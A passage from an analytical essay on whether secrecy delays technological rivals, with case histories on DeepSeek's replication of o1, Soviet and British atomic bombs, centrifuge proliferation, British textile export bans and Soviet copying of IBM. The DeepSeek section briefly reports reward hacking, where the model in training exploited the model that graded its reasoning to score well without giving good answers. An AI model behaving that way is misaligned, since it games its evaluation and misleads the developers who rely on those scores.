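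Rivals now knew that the goal was reachable, but not how to reach it. One popular guess was that o1 searched through many possible lines of reasoning. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a university team's account of its first weeks of work, describes experiments with tree search and with models that score each reasoning step. DeepSeek tried both methods and dropped them, for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the company's path. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether it is right, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the model that scores it. Tree search needs another model to guide it, and that model proved hard to train.

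The method that worked was simpler. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, starts from DeepSeek's existing language model, V3. For each question, the model being trained writes 16 answers. In mathematics, a program compares each one with the known solution; in coding, it runs the answer against tests. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

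If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much each update can change the model. After 10,400 such steps, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, though it had been shown no examples of how to reason during this training.

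The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3, training it on a few thousand cleaned examples before repeating the reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement.

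The o1 announcement probably helped DeepSeek mainly by showing that the goal could be reached, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. DeepSeek already had much of the technique. Its researchers had published the group scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1, as a variant of a 2017 OpenAI algorithm that needed fewer computing resources. Nobody outside the company knows when work on R1 began, so the 130 days between o1 and R1 may understate how long it took.

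What DeepSeek learned from other companies' models is less clear. The company acknowledges that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. The data ended in July 2024, before o1 was released, so o1's reasoning could not have entered that way. DeepSeek also reports that o1 was hard to access from mainland China. This is all DeepSeek's own account, and Anthropic has since accused it of distilling a different model, Claude.

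DeepSeek worked out the rest by trial and error. The team tested the approach on a smaller model before applying it to the large one. It also learned not to use a second neural network to grade reasoning, because the model in training learned to get high scores without giving good answers. DeepSeek estimated that training R1 on top of V3 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of V3 and of the trials on the smaller model, so it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend.

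Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented its own reasoning model on the same day. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports 77.5 on the AIME, also with reinforcement learning and without tree search. That two companies arrived at such similar methods suggests that a strong team could work them out from OpenAI's hint. But they may have had more than the hint. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), the researcher Nathan Lambert mentions earlier rumours that OpenAI had used this kind of training for o1.

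R1 also matched o1 on some tests but not others. It scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 for o1, but only 30.1 per cent, against 47.0, on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI had meanwhile announced a stronger model, o3.

### What the published recipe left out

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method, which made the next round of copying much easier. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists public projects, including some by teams in Hong Kong and Berkeley, that tried to reproduce R1-Zero's behaviour in small models. One model with 7 billion weights scored 43.3 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics exam.

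Replication was harder with larger models. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details and that others were still struggling to reproduce their results. When the team first applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored only 30 on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. By 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release, the team had found four changes that raised the score to 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

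One of those changes loosened the limit on how far a single update can raise the probability of an unlikely word. DeepSeek left its own limit out of the first version of its report. It gave the number in a later, expanded version, and warned that setting it too low harms performance while setting it too high can make training unstable. So at least part of what outsiders lacked was a number that an employee could have told them. Like the wire in the laser, it was explicit knowledge that had not been published, and the outsiders made up for its absence with several weeks of expert work.

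### The attempts nobody hears about

Collins sought out everyone in Britain who was trying to build the laser, so he heard about failures. Nobody has done the same for AI. Developers announce a model that matches a rival's and quietly abandon one that doesn't, and Leahy's warning about his GPT-2 code is a rare exception. Even a broad survey such as *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) can cover only the replications that people wrote up. The successes show that copying from public information is possible and how fast it can be done, but not how often it fails.

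The successful teams were also far from typical. The three physicists came from the top quartile of their profession, Baker's group had spent decades on proteins, and DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1 and more than a hundred others. The company also had 512 advanced chips for the main training. These cases are therefore mainly evidence of how well secrecy works against rivals that are already strong. The same hint from OpenAI might have been of little use to a country or company without such a team.

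### Less publication, faster copying

Leading American developers publish much less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size, structure and data sources in 2020. It withheld all of these from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and released o1 without a methods paper. By January 2025, according to Interconnects, reasoning models were a major area of industrial research without a clear founding paper. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led rating of what companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although its compilers had changed the questions and added companies.

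Chinese developers of open-weight models tend to disclose little about their data but more about their methods. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) found that R1's weights and general structure were public, but its training data and fine-tuning code were not. The expanded report on R1 adds training settings, chip-hours and the size of each dataset, far more than OpenAI has revealed about o1. This openness may not last. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Meta, long the main American advocate of open models, reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first. Baidu, however, had moved towards open releases after R1.

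If less publication meant slower copying, the least documented technologies should have taken longest to match.

| Technology | What followers could see | First close match | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-2 | Paper, smaller versions | Two Brown graduates | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | Detailed paper, outputs | AI21 | 15 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Results, outline of method | Baker's laboratory | 7 months |
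| o1 | Results, general approach, outputs without raw reasoning | DeepSeek and Moonshot | 4 months |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run | Report on method, R1's weights | ByteDance and Tsinghua | 2 months |

The times don't follow that pattern. GPT-3 had the most detailed paper of the three OpenAI models and took longest to match, while o1 had no methods paper and was matched in four months. Cost and motivation probably explain more of the difference. A model like GPT-3 required an enormous training run when few companies thought one worthwhile. By late 2024 many companies were racing, and those with a good language model could add reasoning to it fairly cheaply. The five cases show that a rival's strength and determination can outweigh secrecy, but they can't show that secrecy is useless, since they were chosen because somebody succeeded.

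Comparing the two reasoning cases is more informative, because the technique and the period are nearly the same. Matching o1 from hints took about four months, and beating DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result from a published method took two. The difference suggests that missing information caused perhaps half the delay, but the evidence is weak because the second task was much smaller and the ByteDance team could learn from everything that happened in between.

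Publication widened the range of groups that could follow. In the four months before DeepSeek published R1, the clearest matches to o1 came from well-funded companies, while university researchers were still testing tree search. Within weeks of R1's publication, university groups could reproduce the basic effect in small models. A leader that stops publishing should therefore expect to delay weaker followers, including universities in its own country, more than its closest rivals.

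Copying a method takes time and computing power even when it is fully published. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new method at once would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them from having to find out what works. Leading developers also learn from what others publish, because their researchers still read the academic literature and can use whatever DeepSeek or ByteDance releases. An American developer that publishes nothing still gets this benefit as long as its rivals keep publishing.

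## Case history: nuclear weapons

The United States guarded the atomic bomb more closely than any AI company has guarded a model. It still lost its monopoly in August 1949, four years after its first test, when the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of an American bomb. Eight more states have since built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them. Many other states could probably have built them but chose not to.

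### Secrecy during and after the war

Secrecy began before the bomb project. Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium in December 1940 and wrote to a physics journal about it, but Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details stayed unpublished until after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, then divided the work into compartments so that most staff knew only what their own jobs required. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss problems across groups, which helped both the work and the spies among them.

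Congress made the secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called "restricted data" for all information on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) and on using that material for power. Unlike a secrecy order, which restricts one invention at a time, the Act made all such information secret from the moment anyone produced it until the government released it.

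Even this broad rule was hard to enforce. In 1979 the Energy Department sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the attempt failed and drew attention to the article. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed government report on the subject, which had been declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

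Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security officers caught no spies at Los Alamos, though they had listened to telephone calls and read mail. At least four spies worked there: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019. A ban on foreigners would not have stopped Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, who were Americans. It would have kept out Fuchs, a German refugee who had become British, but also scores of other European émigrés on whom the project depended. Two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had written one of the first arguments that a bomb was feasible.

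### What the spies saved

In June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description and a detailed diagram of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received the documents later that year. His team had already started its own design but decided a copy would be safer. Building the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are modest. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet programme, put it at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian David Holloway believes the secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). Some experts give the spies more credit. Frank Close, who wrote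 a book about the spy Klaus Fuchs, judges that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*. Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, thinks espionage helped Soviet scientists much more than they cared to admit, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

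The estimates differ partly because the witnesses had reputations to defend. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was responsible for the success of the Soviet bomb project. The project's scientists were furious and published the secret record to show how much they had worked out themselves. They acknowledged that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends. MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi report that it also gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. But Khariton said his team still had to do all the calculations and experiments. If he was right, the intelligence may have saved the Soviet Union more money than time.

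The supply of fissile material, rather than the design, may have set the date of the Soviet test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stolen documents cut the design work from six years to four. If the material takes four years to produce, the test comes two years earlier, but if it takes six, the documents save no time. The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, argues that the shortage of uranium and the damaged state of heavy industry slowed the Soviet project most. Groves had secretly bought 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, which Gordin believes hampered the project significantly. Control of a raw material may therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb more than secrecy about the design did.

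An American forecast from 1946 offers a rough check on estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted, without allowing for espionage, that another country could have a bomb in five years, or around 1951. The Soviet test came about two years earlier, which fits the higher estimates. But Bethe and Seitz also overlooked Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the civilian economy to the project, so the match may be a coincidence.

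Secrecy also misled the United States about Soviet progress. Groves knew more about the American project than anyone else, and in late 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. Forecasters who knew less generally came closer. Few of them could take the uranium monopoly into account, because it was classified, and Gordin adds that classification rules stopped American agencies from pooling what they knew. In September 1948, less than a year before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, and the British arrested him in early 1950, after his documents had already helped the Soviets build their bomb.

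### Britain builds its own

The Atomic Energy Act also cut off Britain, an ally. More than twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, but they had to leave their written records behind. Britain started its own programme in 1947 and, like the Soviet Union, tried to copy the American bomb. The former Los Alamos staff wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs, whom nobody yet suspected, was especially useful because he remembered so much and had kept some papers.

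Britain took five years to build a bomb, a year longer than the Soviet Union, although it had people who had worked on the American bomb and the Soviets had none. The Soviets worked from documents, of which the British had few. This suggests that either tacit knowledge was not the main obstacle or a few experts could not carry it. One reason Britain took so long is that its twenty people had seen only part of a laboratory with a technical staff of about 3,000. They could list the components and explain the principle, but often didn't know how to make the parts. The first plan for Britain's atomic research establishment, in 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, besides its industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

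The comparison suggests that a few veterans can't replace a whole organisation. It doesn't show that documents are worth more than people, because Britain also spent less on fissile material than the Soviet Union did, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The American cut-off probably delayed Britain, but nobody can say by how much. The United States resumed close nuclear co-operation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

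### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied these histories in 1995 to find out whether humanity could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. They reasoned that if a design and textbook physics were enough to build a bomb, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first, but their chronology shows the opposite.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
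|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Papers left by Soviet advisers |

India took about ten years to reach its first test, and South Africa about eight to complete its first weapon. According to Gordin, no later programme has been as fast as the American one.

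The two sociologists also interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but said they still relied on judgement developed over years of working beside senior colleagues. A recruit with the right scientific training needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and gave up. In the late 1980s the United States had between fifty and seventy fully experienced designers.

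Such a small group could disappear. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of Mackenzie and Spinardi's work, argues that the skill would die with the people who have it if no new generation learned it, and that recreating it would resemble inventing the bomb again. A government that drives away its own experts runs a similar risk. Everyone would still know that the weapon works, though, which would encourage people to keep trying after early failures.

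MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in the interview evidence. Many of the designers opposed a nuclear test ban, so they had reason to stress how much they learned from testing, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed about the role of judgement. The designers also worked on advanced weapons, which depend more on fine judgement than simple ones do. The times in the table include the production of fissile material, so they don't show how long the design alone took. Every foreign programme that had tested a bomb by 1995 seems to have succeeded the first time, which is surprising if the skill is hard to acquire without a teacher.

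America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two test devices fizzled. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures reflect its ambition as much as missing skill. The move from atomic to hydrogen bombs also counts against a strong version of the argument. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in that step completed it faster than the Americans had. By then each of them had an experienced weapons organisation, which probably mattered more than anything a rival could have withheld.

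Michael Dennis reviewed much the same evidence for the Central Intelligence Agency's journal in 2013. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will seldom stop. Pakistan is his clearest example. China reportedly gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have sped up its programme very little, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build what the drawings showed. Dennis thinks the delay is useful mainly because it gives governments time for diplomacy and other pressure.

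### When the obstacle wears away

Skills that only a few experts once had can become part of a machine that anyone can buy. Dennis's example is a now routine method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but manufacturers later built the procedure into standard equipment. Something similar happened to the machine tools, computers and materials that nuclear programmes depend on.

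In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) asked how this had affected controls on the gas centrifuge, the machine that most recent programmes have used to enrich uranium. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, examined the centrifuge's development in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly all states can now build a basic one without foreign help or anything under export control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. A formerly secret American study, released through the National Security Archive (2022), had also judged small centrifuge plants feasible for the countries without weapons programmes that it examined.

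Kemp finds that access to technology was a real barrier at first but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic machine stayed the same while ordinary industry improved, so controls that had once been hard to get around became easy to avoid. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he said that today's policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. He said the remaining difficulty is running a research programme well. Libya and possibly Iraq failed at this, and he accepts that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

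Iraq had money, foreign equipment and computer programs, and a thorough collection of published research, yet after about fifteen years it still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite its lack of skilled people as a central weakness. But an Israeli air raid had destroyed its main reactor in 1981, and the Gulf War ended the programme, so a lack of know-how was only one of several reasons Iraq failed.

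### Khan's customers

Kemp's findings concern countries that developed centrifuges, some of which, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Most states that did build weapons had some kind of foreign help. The Soviet Union used spies, and China received a reactor from Moscow, which also trained thousands of Chinese engineers. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites a count of at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002.

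The best-known supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European uranium enrichment consortium, and took them to Pakistan. He later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed its customers down. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler project of its own in favour of the stolen plans. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years to complete, whereas countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

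The comparison overstates the harm the stolen plans did, because Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries in the faster group and was attempting a harder design. Montgomery himself observes that the states seeking help are often those least able to use it. Still, the comparison shows that someone who steals plans can acquire ideas the owner has discarded without learning why.

Khan's customers also became easier to watch. They used the same parts, so an agency that recognised one shipment could recognise others. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and the interception in 2003 of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya helped expose the network. Controls on equipment helped here by making buyers reveal themselves. North Korea fits Montgomery's argument less well. It chose a better version of Khan's centrifuge and learned to make the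 parts itself, probably by 2009. Its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not speed that test. But Montgomery accepts that Khan's technology has helped North Korea build a larger stockpile.

### Unable or unwilling

Most countries capable of building the bomb never tried very hard, so the small number of nuclear states may owe less to controls than it appears. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored the idea and went no further, while Brazil and Argentina made limited attempts. Montgomery attributes much of this to weak motives. Kemp points out that such countries valued good relations with the United States, and also cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which nearly all nations have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

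We can judge whether secrecy keeps countries from getting the bomb only by looking at countries that wanted one. The useful cases are those that tried hard and either failed or took longer than they should have. There are few of these, and air raids, sabotage and bad management also affected most of them. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all badly wanted the bomb and got it. There is therefore little evidence from nuclear history that withholding know-how can stop a capable and determined state, although doing so may well have delayed some.

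Delay can also affect whether a government chooses to continue. A government that would complete a three-year weapons programme may give up one that would take ten. Controls that slowed a weakly motivated state may therefore have stopped its programme, but the histories rarely record how close such decisions were.

### Experts leaving and students returning

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states. The United States paid for programmes that gave the scientists civilian work. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that after fifteen years these programmes had made slow progress, yet the feared exodus had not happened. Many scientists emigrated, but to Western countries. Because the programmes progressed slowly, they can't fully explain why the feared exodus didn't happen.

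Carrigan offers another explanation, that countries building a bomb rarely want foreign staff. Successful programmes almost always relied on their own scientists. In the early years they sent some of these scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear power, and then brought them home to teach others. South Africa is her main example. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Others went abroad under Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

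This fits what is known about tacit knowledge. A returning scientist brings practical skill, speaks the language, knows the local institutions and can stay for decades. A hired foreigner may be most useful for one specific problem. Dennis mentions Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist who appears to have helped Iran with one part of its programme. Without such a person, even small problems can cause serious setbacks. Carrigan describes how a minor assembly mistake destroyed a number of Iranian centrifuges and probably took the engineers weeks to trace.

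In her view, governments were therefore monitoring the wrong direction of travel. The US and Russian governments worried about experts leaving Russia, but hardly anyone monitored who was coming in to learn, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. This implies that controls should cover visiting trainees and what they do after they return home, as well as experts who might sell their services.

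But Carrigan started from programmes that succeeded and looked back at how they had trained their staff. She does not say how many foreign trainees never worked on a weapon, or how many stayed abroad and strengthened the country that had taught them. Without those numbers, her finding is a reason to pay attention to trainees but a poor basis for excluding them. A country that refuses to let trained foreigners stay may even complete the transfer of know-how to its rival by sending them home.

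### What does not carry over to AI

The greatest difference from AI is that a bomb needs fissile material, which no one can copy. Construction of the reactors that made American plutonium employed 45,000 people at its peak. A stolen design was useless without an industry to produce the material, and inspectors can look for such an industry. AI depends on advanced chips in a similar way, but chips are commercial goods, already installed in many countries and useful for many other purposes. A rival that steals model weights may already own enough chips to run them the same day.

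Practice is also much easier to get in AI. Nuclear tests were costly, politically sensitive and hard to measure, which is partly why designers took ten years to train. AI researchers can run small experiments every day, and only the largest training runs are comparably scarce. The need for tacit skill should therefore delay AI rivals for less time than it delayed nuclear ones. A leader in AI also cannot count on rivals to hold back, because AI earns money and helps with almost every kind of work, whereas most states decided that they were better off without the bomb.

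The speed of AI progress, however, would make delaying a rival far more valuable than it was with nuclear weapons. A 1945-type bomb was still a terrible weapon decades later, so a rival that built one two years late had most of what it wanted. History Today describes the time that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union as insignificant compared with a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades. In AI, a model two years behind the leader's is obsolete for many purposes.

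## Case histories: textile machines, Soviet computers, chip engineers and encryption

Governments have also tried to keep civilian technologies from rivals. These attempts resemble AI more closely than the atomic bomb does, because private companies owned much of the know-how, sold products that contained it and competed for the people who had it. Britain tried to control textile machinery, and the Western allies tried to control computers during the Cold War. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have tried to control chipmaking, and the United States also tried to control encryption software. It is usually clear what the government controlled and how it got out, but much harder to tell how long the control itself held a rival back or what losses it caused.

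### Britain's spinners and their machines

In 1719 Britain banned skilled workers from taking their trades to rival countries and penalised anyone who tried to recruit them. At first the worry was losing iron founders and watchmakers. After 1750 foreign spies turned to cotton machinery, and Parliament banned the export of machines as well. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists textile acts of 1774, 1781 and 1782, and later ones on the metal trades and the recruitment of coal miners. France kept hiring British workers and acquiring British machines despite these laws, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the two countries' rivalry.

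The most famous emigrant was Samuel Slater, who started in a Derbyshire cotton mill as a boy and rose to supervisor. The mill used machines designed by Richard Arkwright, who had patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769. Slater sailed for America in 1789. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America’s Cotton Revolution* reports that he carried no documents but had memorised everything he could about the machines and how Arkwright ran them.

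Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, and his partners had already bought machinery based on Arkwright's design but couldn't get it to work, according to the New England Historical Society's *Flashback Photo Sam Slater Wildly Successful Startup 1790*. Brown told Slater that the firm was "destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning", in a letter quoted by the Rhode Island Historical Society. In another passage, quoted by City Journal, he called his machine "too imperfect to afford much encouragement". Slater inspected the equipment in January 1790 and had a water-powered mill running by the end of the year.

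Brown's machines had been useless without a skilled worker. Slater had no drawings, but he needed less than a year to get machines working. Brown's machines were imperfect copies, however, so Slater may have supplied correct dimensions as well as skill. Accurate drawings might have replaced part of his contribution.

America got its first successful water-powered cotton mill 21 years after Arkwright's patent. The law can't explain all of that delay. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, attributes the timing to a mixture of market forces, technical constraints and efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

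Smugglers took the machines out through the ordinary ports. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short summary of Jeremy's research, describes customs and security services as far too weak to stop them. Exporters could buy insurance against seizure. The mathematician Charles Babbage, writing in the 1830s, quoted evidence that the premium was 30 to 40 per cent. If the insurers paid out the full value and still made money, customs officers must have seized less than 30 or 40 per cent of the insured goods. For a foreign buyer who could afford the premium, the ban worked much like an export tax.

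In 1824 a parliamentary committee reported on the ban on emigration. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the committee concluded that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the ban, and that neither the existing laws nor any new one was likely to stop a determined worker from leaving. It also found that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would face penalties for having left. The law had therefore helped foreign employers keep skilled British workers. Parliament repealed it that year.

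Britain's ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843. In 1826, Manchester machine makers petitioned Parliament because they had to refuse foreign orders worth £20,000 while their workmen went hungry. According to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the petitioners said that foreign agents were in the city to hire the workmen but had promised to stop if they could buy the machines. One member of Parliament recalled that Britain had once stopped selling copper sheathing to France. The French had responded by building their own factories, and the one at Rouen had become a formidable competitor.

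All these witnesses wanted repeal, and some stood to profit from it, so they may have exaggerated. But the conflict they described between the interests of machine makers and manufacturers was real. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, Babbage argued that the ban sacrificed machine makers for the imagined benefit of the manufacturers who used their machines. He thought its supporters overestimated how well new inventions could be kept secret and underestimated how much British machine makers could still improve them.

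Jeremy concludes that the policy became more and more contradictory and unenforceable, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. Who held the know-how also changed. In the 1780s much of it belonged to individual artisans like Slater. Later it passed to small teams of specialists, and then into machine tools that could produce accurate parts without such rare skill. A generation after Parliament passed a rule, the know-how it had correctly targeted was therefore held elsewhere.

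### CoCom and the Soviet copy of IBM

From about 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members agreed on lists of goods and technology that they would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. Semiconductors were an early concern. CoCom had controls on transistors by the mid-1950s, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*

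In 1967 the Soviet leadership accepted that its measures to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was still growing. Leading scientists had proposed other options, but the government ignored them and chose to copy the IBM 360, an American family of computers introduced in 1964 that could all run the same programs. The Soviet version was called Ryad. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, reconstruct the decision from declassified archives.

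The plan made good sense because a proven design would save years of development, and compatible machines could use IBM's large library of software. The Soviet Union also had real examples to study. IBM had permission to export a number of System/360 machines to Eastern Europe, and in *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) the CIA suspected that Soviet agents had illegally obtained others, along with documentation. The agency thought access to these machines had probably shortened the work on a prototype, but that it did nothing to reduce the effort of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

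Soviet planners had wanted series production to begin in 1970 and seemed to expect 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975. In August 1973 the programme was at least three years late, and the CIA expected only a few hundred machines in 1975. Even 3,000 of the simplest models would have needed 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. The whole Soviet industry made 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the programme had to share them with the military. The machines would also have needed about 10,000 magnetic disc units, which Soviet industry barely made. IBM's software proved harder to adapt than expected, and no single authority was in charge.

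Copying was also expensive. A senior Soviet scientist had estimated the cost at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, compared with about $5 billion for IBM's original. The official rate overvalued the ruble, so the true ratio was probably lower. Even so, this contrasts sharply with the firms Mansfield studied, which usually copied a product for less than its inventor had spent. By the time Ryad machines reached customers, IBM was selling the successor to its original, the 370.

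The Soviet Union stole technology on an enormous scale. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the effort. Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that the KGB set up a directorate for scientific espionage in 1970. Its collectors joined trade delegations. On a visit to Boeing, one Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

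The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* summarised the papers in 1987. Between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet programme fully met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries, about half of the total. About 70 per cent of the items it acquired in the West were under export control. Soviet officials estimated the two ministries that benefited most had saved $800 million in research costs. The scale of the programme is hard to dispute, although these officials had an incentive to boast to their superiors.

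The controlled share was still about 70 per cent in the early 1980s, after the West had tightened its rules. This figure does not show whether tightening had an effect, because a longer control list would itself raise the share, and the share does not measure the total. A second chapter of the same study, *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, reports that Soviet buyers were paying at least twice the market price for illegal goods and filled only about a third of their requirements in a given year. It infers that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it.

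Despite this theft, the Academies' panel estimated that the Soviet Union was still 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technologies and wasn't catching up. A 1986 CIA report put the semiconductor lag at eight to nine years, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote that Soviet computers and microelectronics had trailed Western standards by 15 years.

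The main reason was that engineers could learn little from a chip about how the factory had made it. American companies needed great care and considerable time to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even with every manufacturing detail and all the equipment. Soviet engineers had only a few samples to work from, and their managers faced punishment for missing monthly quotas but got little reward for adopting anything new. Secrecy within the Soviet Union also isolated laboratories from one another and from the design bureaus that needed their results, so they duplicated work and repeated errors.

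The panel thought that dependence on outdated Western equipment might have widened the Soviet lag behind the West, particularly in computing. Copying IBM's design also took resources from domestic projects in which Soviet engineers would have learned to solve technical problems themselves.

The West also made theft less useful by planting flawed technology. After reading the Farewell papers, Weiss proposed that the CIA supply Soviet collectors with altered products. He reports that flawed chips went into military equipment and defective plans disrupted a tractor factory. Weiss had an interest in calling his own idea a success, but the logic is sound. Thieves who suspect sabotage have to test everything they steal, and the method puts no burden on the leader's researchers.

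### How much credit CoCom deserves

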